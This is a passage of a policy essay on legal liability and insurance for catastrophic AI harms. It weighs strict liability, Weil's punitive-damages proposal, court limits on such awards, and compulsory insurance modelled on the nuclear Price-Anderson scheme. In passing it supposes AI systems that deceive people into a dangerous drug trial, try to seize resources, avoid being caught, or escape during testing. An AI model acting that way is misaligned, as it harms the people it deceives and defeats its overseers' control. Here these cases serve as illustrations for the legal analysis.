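The calculations above probably understate how careful some developers would be, because they count only current assets. The owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. Trout discusses work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who show that the prospect of this loss can make a company more careful than the simple analysis predicts, and sometimes more careful than is efficient.

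If the developer in the example had $5 billion in assets but its owners expected another $30 billion in profits, they would have $35 billion at stake, enough to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile under negligence but not under strict liability. The victims could still collect much less than $35 billion, because most of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms and staff. Trout notes that such assets are often hard to sell after a default and that the staff can leave. A developer could therefore take adequate precautions and still leave its victims largely uncompensated.

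Reputation works in a similar way. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of empirical research concluding that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more effectively than the damages they pay. The studies behind it date from 1983 and 1993, and one concerns corporate fraud. They are better evidence about a company that survives a scandal than about one that a catastrophe would destroy. For the second kind of company, losing its reputation mostly means losing its future profits, so counting both in full would count much of the same loss twice.

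Managers could lose their jobs, shares and standing if the company fails, even if the government rescues it. That risk should make them more careful before a disaster, but it can have the opposite effect afterwards, since a manager who is about to lose everything has a personal reason to gamble.

The threat of commercial failure can also reduce care. Evans and Gilpatric distinguish between companies that mainly fear ruin from an accident and those that mainly fear ruin from low profits. The second kind may be even less careful than the simple judgment-proof analysis predicts, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Trout reports that financially distressed companies do have less safe products or more workplace injuries, though other effects of tight budgets could explain this. He thinks many AI startups fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear a rare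 disaster.

Trout also asks which AI developers would be unable to pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that such a bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It could plausibly have bankrupted Mistral, Cohere and several other startups, perhaps including Anthropic. He was unsure about OpenAI. The largest startups have grown a great deal since then, so fewer developers would be unable to pay $20 billion today. But the harm could exceed what insurers can cover, and a trillion-dollar disaster would probably bankrupt any of these companies.

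Trout concludes that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favors compulsory insurance, but this conclusion weakens the standard argument for it. He may be right about Altman and Musk. But he also reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that companies behave as Shavell predicted, and many AI developers have leaders who are less rich and less convinced that they are deciding humanity's future.

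### A rule designed for small harms

A legislature might write a liability rule with car crashes and bad medical advice in mind, without considering that it also covers catastrophes. Under that rule, a developer will have good reason to prevent the harms it can pay for, and it will also take cheap precautions against catastrophes. In Ramakrishnan's example, even strict liability leads the developer to buy the basic regime, which halves the risk.

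The developer may also take expensive precautions if they prevent ordinary accidents. Under strict liability, it would choose the comprehensive regime if that regime also prevented more than $145 million of ordinary claims that the cheaper regimes would not prevent. Better computer security might meet that condition, because it stops small intrusions as well as large ones.

The rule is unlikely to make a developer with limited assets buy an expensive precaution that only helps against a ruinous disaster. Costly safeguards against helping someone create a pathogen are probably an example, because developers face no routine pathogen claims that these safeguards would also prevent.

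A large carmaker can pay for a crash, so strict liability and a correctly set negligence standard lead it to take the same precautions, and the choice between them depends on other things, such as the cost of litigation. When the harm exceeds the company's assets, the two rules can lead to different precautions, and a stricter standard of care can leave the public less safe. The best rule for frontier developers therefore depends partly on such scenarios, which most scholarship on AI liability has left out.

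## Can strict liability and punitive damages cover harms that no one could compensate?

Weil's proposal relies on developers often being able to pay for a small accident even when they could never pay for a catastrophe. If an AI system injures a few people in a way that could easily have been far worse, he would make the developer pay for both the injuries and the catastrophe it risked, while the company still has money for a court to collect.

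Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes combining two changes to the law. Strict liability would let the victims of a small accident win without proving carelessness, and punitive damages would add a charge for the catastrophe that did not happen. Weil has since renamed the paper "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", and the *Oregon Law Review* plans to publish it in 2027.

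### How a jury would set the award

Weil's main example is an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. In the example, the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of damage on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

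The example leaves out the probability of the small accident. In the forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil writes that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A $2 billion award achieves this only if the small accident is certain to happen. If the accident had a one in ten chance, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil allows for this in the AXRP interview when he talks of spreading the uninsurable risk across the cases that courts can compensate. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky had applied similar reasoning to wrongdoers who often escape a lawsuit. If only one victim in four sues, for example, each one who sues should collect four times the loss.

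The jury also has to know which harms count as uninsurable. In 2024 Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies seemed to be around $10 billion, though his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by showing that they can buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward the punitive award.

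Weil also wants the jury to base the award partly on how far the measures that prevent the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Let *U* be the expected uninsurable harm, *q* the chance of the small accident, and *e* the percentage by which *U* falls when precautions reduce *q* by 1 percent. A simple version of the award is *eU/q*. If halving the chance of the accident also halves the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1 and the developer pays the full amount, *U/q*. If it reduces the risk of catastrophe by only a quarter, *e* is 0.5 and the developer pays half. The smaller award still encourages the right amount of care, but it charges the developer for only half of the risk, so it might release a model that was not worth the danger.

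Weil would also amend wrongful death statutes so that damages include the value of a person's life to that person. He thinks the figure of about $10 million per life that federal agencies use would be fine. Under the ordinary rules, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, though he doubts that courts would apply the rules so literally.

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar called "foom liability", after a slang word for sudden self-improvement by an AI. As AXRP describes it, Hanson's formula uses a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and the award grows exponentially with the number of items an accident involves. If each item tripled the award, for example, the award for an accident involving four items would be 81 times the harm. Hanson hoped a fixed formula would limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that many items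 are matters of degree and sees no good reason to weight them equally. He would accept a statutory formula if its inputs were easy to estimate and it tracked the real risk, but he does not think anyone has one yet.

### An illustration with a $5 billion developer

Suppose that, under the basic safety regime, the model made by Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. All the figures except the developer's assets are illustrative. Victims could collect at most $5 billion, which leaves $195 billion uncollectable, with an expected value of $1.95 billion. If the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million, the punitive award for that accident must be $19.5 billion, or 1,950 times the loss, to match the expected uncollectable harm.

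The developer cannot pay that much because it has only $5 billion. Its expected payment for the accident is therefore $500 million instead of $1.95 billion. It could pay the full charge only if the small accident had at least a 39 percent chance of happening.

The shortfall matters less than one might expect. The next table assumes that the small accident is always ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and that the developer is strictly liable for both but can lose at most $5 billion. Each cost includes the price of the precautions.

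| Safety regime | Chance of small accident | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, compensation only | Developer's expected cost with $19.5 billion award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | $102 million | $1.1 billion |
| Basic | 10% | 1% | $61 million | $560 million |
| Advanced | 5% | 0.5% | $75.5 million | $325 million |
| Comprehensive | 1% | 0.1% | $205.1 million | $255 million |

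If the developer pays only compensation, it again chooses the basic regime. With the punitive award, it chooses the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, even though the developer could pay only about a quarter of the award. Bankruptcy is a strong enough threat because the small accident is much more likely than the catastrophe. Weil's proposal can therefore lead companies to take more care even if they could never pay all they owe.

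The award would be difficult to estimate. A jury that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 would award $195 million, a hundredth as much. Weil expects rival experts to testify about the risk. The jury would have to ask what the developer should have believed when it deployed the system, because by the time of the trial everyone would know the catastrophe had not happened.

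Weil thinks jury errors are tolerable as long as they don't systematically lean in one direction. That is right for a developer that can pay any award, but may not be for one with limited assets. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $8 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to lose only $2.5 billion.

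### Constitutional limits on the award

The Supreme Court has limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a buyer lost about $4,000 in value because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The Court rejected a $2 million punitive award, 500 times the loss. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

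Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the award in the illustration is 1,950 times. If courts limited the award to nine times the $10 million loss, the developer's expected cost would be $70 million with the basic regime and $80 million with the advanced one, so it would return to the basic regime. The developer would have to owe more than $3.25 billion in total for the small accident before the comprehensive regime became its cheapest choice. That is much less than the $19.5 billion in the illustration, but still 325 times the loss.

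The Court has sometimes let juries consider potential harm when they set punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. This supports Weil's proposal, since the awards he proposes depend on harm that might have happened.

*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled that a jury may treat danger to other people as evidence of how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's example, almost all of the $2 billion reflects danger to people who never joined the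 drug trial.

Most states also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would abolish that requirement. Some developers might meet it anyway. Ramakrishnan expects a company would invite punitive damages if it admitted that it released a dangerous model because it could not reduce the risk. But strict liability would also cover developers who behaved reasonably, and Weil recognizes that his proposal fits poorly with many people's view of punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behavior. He also notes that courts did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's reform, and he thinks they are unlikely to adopt his.

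Weil therefore looks mainly to legislation, and he argues in the AXRP interview that a statute would warn companies about the awards in advance. That would help with *Gore*, which rested partly on the lack of fair notice. It would help less with *Williams*, because the other people put at risk would still not be parties to the lawsuit. Weil has also considered sending part of each award to an AI safety fund, but the developer would still be paying for risks to those people.

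A civil penalty might avoid the problem. A state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, so the state could fine a developer for endangering everyone without treating 100 trial participants as if they bore the whole risk. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the test is whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offense, not whether it is a large multiple of one victim's loss. No court has decided whether a fine based on the expected cost of an AI catastrophe would pass that test.

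Expanding liability through legislation also looks politically difficult. Weil told AXRP that statutes reforming tort law almost always limit liability. He hopes that if people seriously proposed banning advanced models, a duty to pay for risk would look moderate.

### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

The comprehensive regime does well in the illustration because it reduces both risks together. Suppose the developer could instead buy a $20 million patch that stops every small accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. Its expected cost would be $80 million with the basic regime and the patch, compared with $255 million with the comprehensive regime, so it would buy the patch. The risk of catastrophe would then stay at 1 percent instead of falling to 0.1 percent, and the public would lose the warning that small accidents provide.

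In the clinical trial case, such a patch could block the AI system from contacting participants but leave its willingness to deceive people unchanged. Under Weil's test, the jury should then award very little, because the cheapest way to prevent the small accident does not reduce the uninsurable risk. That would spare the developer the wasted $20 million, but it would then choose the basic regime without the patch. When cheap patches are available, the test can therefore prevent a perverse incentive without giving the developer a reason to reduce the uninsurable risk.

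Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. On AXRP, he answers related doubts about warning accidents. He says the proposal doesn't need many small accidents, only a high chance that each dangerous system would cause one before it causes a catastrophe. Even that accident need not happen, because a developer that expects it will take precautions. He also suggests why a system's danger might become apparent early. The system might have no goals beyond its current task, and so no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, or it might try to seize resources before it is capable enough to succeed. If one system shows no warning signs, a slightly different version might.

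These replies make some warnings plausible. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was roughly the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did modest harm but raised a serious question about how much worse it could have been. But his replies concern accidents that happen naturally and barely address companies that deliberately prevent them. Punitive damages are most useful against catastrophes that share a cause with ordinary accidents, and nobody yet knows how many do.

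### Is frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

The other half of the proposal is strict liability, which the victims of the small accident need if they cannot prove negligence. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* uses the example of blasting, where debris may land in an unexpected place whatever precautions the crew takes. "Ultrahazardous" is another name for "abnormally dangerous".

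American courts use two versions of the test, both from the American Law Institute. The 1977 version has six factors:

- how high the risk is
- how severe the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the activity is suited to the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The 2010 version requires that the activity not be common and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

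Weil considers frontier training clearly uncommon, at least with current technology, because it requires so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about whether the risk is high enough even when everyone is careful. Ramakrishnan thinks the requirement that the activity be uncommon will become harder to meet as dangerous capabilities spread. He cites an April 2026 forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that openly available Chinese models would match Anthropic's hacking capabilities within a year and a half. Weil could answer that the most advanced models of any period will still be rare. But a model that counted as abnormally dangerous in 2026 might not in 2029, even if it could do just as much damage.

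Another obstacle is that courts are reluctant to apply the doctrine to sellers. They have refused, for example, to treat gun sales as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from improper use. A company that trains a model and runs it on its own servers resembles the blasting crew, while a company that lets anyone download the model looks more like the gun seller. The doctrine might therefore be least useful where the developer has the least control over how the model is used. A legislature could remove these obstacles by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

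### Deciding whether to build the model at all

Economists favor strict liability partly because it affects both how much of a dangerous activity people do and how carefully they do it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. If he drives carefully, hardly any court would call the detour negligent. Under strict liability he would have to compensate anyone he hit, so he would take the detour only if the view was worth the added risk.

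In his July 2026 manuscript "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", Weil argues that negligence law has the same gap for AI. Ramakrishnan quotes him as saying that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". No court could name a precaution the developer should have taken against such failures, and in Weil's view negligence law does not treat the decision to build the model as careless.

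Ramakrishnan disagrees. He thinks a jury could find it careless to release a model that still carries a large risk, even if no one knows how to reduce it. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case about a model's dangerously misaligned behavior in which an AI developer argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, answered the *Raine* suit by pointing to its safety testing.

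Ramakrishnan is persuasive about a company that knowingly releases a very dangerous model. But the lawsuits he relies on are few and recent, and they don't involve the less obvious decisions that worry Weil. Weil told AXRP that courts do not ask a careful driver why he chose an SUV over a small car, and that they would not ask a developer why it built a large language model instead of a specialized scientific one. A jury would also find it hard to say that a company's fifth model of the year added too little to justify its risk.

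Strict liability would make the company consider the risk in each of these decisions, as long as it could pay for the harm. Weil adds that negligence law would not encourage developers to invent new precautions, because it only requires established ones. But when a harm would bankrupt the company, negligence can lead it to take better care, so the rule that leads to the best number of models does not always make them safest.

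### Benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it can make developers too cautious, because they collect only part of the benefit their models provide. For example, a feature that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases might provide $100 million of benefits, of which the developer collects $30 million, while its reasonable but mistaken suggestions cause $40 million of harm. Society would be $60 million better off with the feature, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million on it and switch it off. Under a well-applied negligence rule, the developer would keep it.

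Ramakrishnan gives examples in which strict liability for misuse seems plainly wrong. One model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Another makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. Few people would hold either developer liable just because its product was useful to a criminal. Ramakrishnan also points out that liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market, even though vaccines benefit many people who never buy them.

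Weil would deal with the problem through subsidies. If AI development benefits the public, governments can support it with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting companies impose risks without liability. Shavell makes a similar argument about strict liability in general. Weil thinks excusing developers from liability makes sense only if liability would reduce the benefits of AI by more than it reduces the risks, and there is no better way to reward those benefits.

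Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect decisions about particular features. If the government gave the developer in the example a $1 billion grant, the developer would still save $10 million by switching off the diagnostic tool. The subsidy would have to reward that capability specifically, and a government would need a lot of expertise to set thousands of such payments. He doubts that a legislature will create this system, and he does not think courts should choose a liability rule as if it already existed.

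Ramakrishnan has the better argument about ordinary uses of AI. The argument is weaker against Weil's punitive damages, because a reasonable mistake about a rare disease is not evidence of a risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe and should not lead to an extra award. It is also weaker against strict liability that applies only to dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers can define them.

### Where does a dangerous capability begin?

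Sending email efficiently is not abnormally dangerous, and designing new pathogens presumably is. Ramakrishnan considers three cases in between: a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own in a way that could kill thousands of people, one that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated software, and one that can find them only in simple software. He sees no deep distinction among these abilities. The first model is more likely to cause serious harm, so releasing it requires more caution and a better justification, but courts already weigh risk against justification under negligence law.

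The answer could also change once many models can carry out cyberattacks, because publishing another one may then help defenders find and fix weaknesses more than it helps attackers. Ramakrishnan treats the balance between attack and defense as an open question. If publication did help defenders more, strict liability would discourage a release that made people safer.

A legislature can set a boundary even where no natural one exists. Speed limits work, for example, although nothing special happens at 65 miles an hour. Several proposals set different liability rules for different levels of capability, so that lawmakers can cover advanced AI without imposing the same rule on simple systems.

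A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, declares developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Its category of high-capability models excludes those designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting, so an ordinary spam filter would fall outside it. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues in part that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. That is an odd reason for this kind of strict liability, which applies to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful.

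Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had sketched a similar liability scheme in an appendix to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would apply strict liability to AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could return to ordinary fault-based rules.

Scherer's proposal relies on an agency to certify AI systems instead of a fixed list of features, and developers of certified AI would face only negligence claims. This limit on liability gives companies a reason to have their systems examined, and the agency can change its standards as the technology changes. The proposal again raises the question of whether a regulator would know what to approve.

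Liability is also harder to assign when different companies work on the same system. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. He thinks the developer should not pay unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. Weil's approach could accommodate this to some extent. He told AXRP that a court should ask which steps in the chain were abnormally dangerous and apply negligence to the others. Adapting a model for medical use might be an ordinary step, though training it might not be.

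Tiers work best when a system has only one use. A spam filter belongs in the bottom tier, but a single frontier model can answer medical questions, write software and help someone attack a power grid. If strict liability covers everything that model does, it also applies when the model teaches programming or helps with a diagnosis. A legislature could avoid this by limiting strict liability to catastrophic harm, but Weil's punitive damages depend on lawsuits over small accidents. To cover these accidents without covering every bad diagnosis, the law would have to limit strict liability to accidents that result from a dangerous capability or from the system pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Courts would then have to decide in each case whether the accident qualified.

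## Can compulsory insurance or a state guarantee fill the gap?

A developer with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than $5 billion in court, whichever liability rule applies. Insurance avoids this limit because the developer pays the premium before any accident. If the premium rises with the risk, the developer bears some of the cost of a disaster too large for it to pay for afterwards.

### How a premium changes the developer's choice

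Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer, whose model could cause $200 billion of harm, is strictly liable and must carry a policy that pays once the developer has spent its own $5 billion. The insurer can see which safety regime the developer uses and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Each cost in the table is the sum of the price of the precautions, the premium and the developer's own expected loss.

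| Required cover | Cost with basic regime | Cost with advanced regime | Cost with comprehensive regime | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $2 billion | $80 million | $85 million | $207 million | Basic |
| $20 billion | $260 million | $175 million | $225 million | Advanced |
| $35 billion | $410 million | $250 million | $240 million | Comprehensive |

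The thresholds are still $8 billion for the advanced regime and $37.5 billion for the comprehensive one, but cover now counts toward them along with the developer's assets. The developer would therefore need more than $3 billion of cover to choose the advanced regime and more than $32.5 billion to choose the comprehensive one. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion, which would lead the developer to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one.

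The law has to make the cover compulsory, because no company that cared only about money would buy it voluntarily. Under the basic regime, a $20 billion policy costs the developer $200 million and pays only damages that the developer would otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy.

The premium also has to fall when precautions improve. If the insurer charged a flat $100 million, the developer would stay with the basic regime, because moving to the advanced one would cost it $40 million and save it only $25 million of its own expected losses.

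Insurance can even make a company less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. A developer with $5 billion has a good reason to prevent a $4 billion accident, but it loses that reason if a flat-rate policy covers the whole loss. According to Trout, Weil would reduce this problem by having the policy pay only after the developer's own assets run out, as in the table.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and cite the discounts car insurers give for safe driving. But car insurers have records of millions of crashes, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

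### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a commercial reactor must assume all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defenses. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the owner or the maker of a faulty valve was careless.

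Each nuclear site carries a $500 million insurance policy, and if the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Suppose an accident costs the public $10 billion. The site's policy pays the first $500 million, and the owners then pay $100 million per reactor. They owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so some victims could wait over four years for their money.

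The two layers provide up to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Media reports put the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

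The scheme worked well for victims of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so the second has not been tested.

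The second layer does little for deterrence. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the failed reactor pays the same $100 million as the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away. Owners have other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing the plant and its license, but the shared payment adds almost nothing to them.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners would pay higher premiums if they were fully liable. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is and how much it would cost. When the limit was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. Grist reports a much higher estimate of about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, which it attributes to the federal Energy Information Administration. The average site paid a premium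 of only about $1.5 million in 2025. Analysts disagree this much about reactors, which engineers have studied for decades, so they are unlikely to agree on the value of a cap for AI developers.

A handful of AI companies would also struggle to build a similar pool. To provide $32.5 billion of cover, five developers would each have to pledge $6.5 billion, which is more than the developer in the example owns.

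### Critical AI Occurrences

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to frontier AI. It proposes a category of "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon involved, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Because the category includes near misses, it could cover a break-in that did modest damage but might have shut down a power grid.

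Developers would be strictly liable for these events and would lose most of their defenses, though a victim who had caused the harm or failed to limit it might recover less. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Trout argues that this reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to each developer, because they don't also have to insure everyone else involved.

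A drawback of exclusivity is that if a hospital carelessly connected a model to its equipment and caused a disaster, the developer would pay and the hospital would not. Trout relies on economic research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. This is probably true of a model that escapes during testing, but less clearly true of one that someone else has modified.

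Trout would also cap the developer's liability. He suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers build less without making them more careful. He adds that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive, and that with compulsory insurance, even a cap higher than a developer could pay would give it more to lose.

But $200 billion is ten times his later estimate of what commercial insurers could cover. Trout reports that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which also has to support every other risk they insure. A $200 billion cap would therefore need either a government guarantee or an insurance pool far larger than any that exists.

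### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it adopts a precaution, or pay for safety research. In a December 2025 article, he examines when these efforts outweigh moral hazard and concludes that they have the most potential with rare disasters that injure people other than the company's customers. Those people can't punish the company by leaving, as customers can when a product is unreliable.

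Some of the evidence is encouraging. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout also cites a 2019 study of drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. That is stronger support than theory alone, but drilling accidents, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for insurers to learn from.

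The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. Its liability insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout treats this as evidence that private oversight can work. It did work in this case, but it was backed by a federal agency that licensed the plants, and AI developers have no comparable regulator.

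Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from it that insurers will find it very hard to judge how risky a particular AI company is. As Trout describes their argument, premiums would probably depend on things insurers can easily check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products. A careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

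Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers have done by requiring customers to log in with more than a password. He also argues that even a crude premium discourages companies from releasing dangerous systems too widely. Both points are fair, but a crude premium would not lead the developer in the example to go beyond the basic regime. Making a further precaution a condition of cover could, if the insurer knew which one to require. Multi-factor login was an established precaution when insurers began to require it, but nobody knows what would reliably keep a much more capable AI system under control.

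Insurers also have incentives that work against safety. In other industries they have underpriced risks to win customers, and have encouraged companies to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives after someone reported a safety problem internally. That might make executives act on such reports, but it would also give them a reason to discourage reporting.

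### Designing the mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve very little. If many companies had to carry $100 million policies for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete on price and wait to see what went wrong. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban the use of captive insurers. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Under the assumptions in the table, $2 billion is not enough to change the developer's choice, so the insurer would have to make the advanced regime a condition of cover.

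Insurers may not want to sell such a policy. Trout has talked to insurers and expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of perhaps 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, and to threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover if they do not.

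A mutual could borrow its members' engineers, who know more about frontier models than any insurer does. But this would let developers influence their own safety inspections, and Trout is probably not worried enough about that. He hopes that requiring a strong credit rating would stop the mutual from underpricing the risk, but rating agencies don't have data on AI catastrophes either. He acknowledges that a monopoly insurer might oppose a higher industry standard of care, because the standard could expose its other customers to more liability.

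### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers were preparing to cover less AI risk even as scholars proposed that they cover more. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that protect executives and those that cover professional mistakes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes physical harm from a company's cover for its products and completed work.

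Insurers must file such exclusions with state regulators before using them, but filing them does not mean they will be used. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* lists AIG and Chubb among the insurers that have the option to use them in the future. It also reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, had called AI exclusions a "backward step" and would recommend that clients avoid insurers who impose them.

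By contrast, leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, and some policies exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

Insurers are especially worried about a failure that affects many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from businesses that all relied on the same faulty model. Insurance works by spreading losses among customers who are unlikely to suffer them together, but a large part of the economy uses models from a few developers.

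The new exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. They matter less for catastrophic harm, which insurers had largely excluded already. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models, but its limit is $50 million, one-sixtieth of what the developer in the example would need before considering the advanced regime. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer called Testudo, says in the *Hindustan Times* article that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells it.

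American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Congress created another source of compensation for the victims of those accidents, and nobody has created one for people harmed by AI.

### The cost of paying victims through liability insurance

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's principles, has a different objection to relying on liability insurance. In an abstract that the law professor Christopher Robinette posted online, Geistfeld argues that many victims of AI accidents are already insured, for example through their health plans. If a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice and needs $50,000 of treatment, her health insurer may pay for it. If the developer is strictly liable, its insurer has to cover the same injury, and the developer raises prices to recover the cost of that insurance, so the public pays for two policies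 that cover the same injury.

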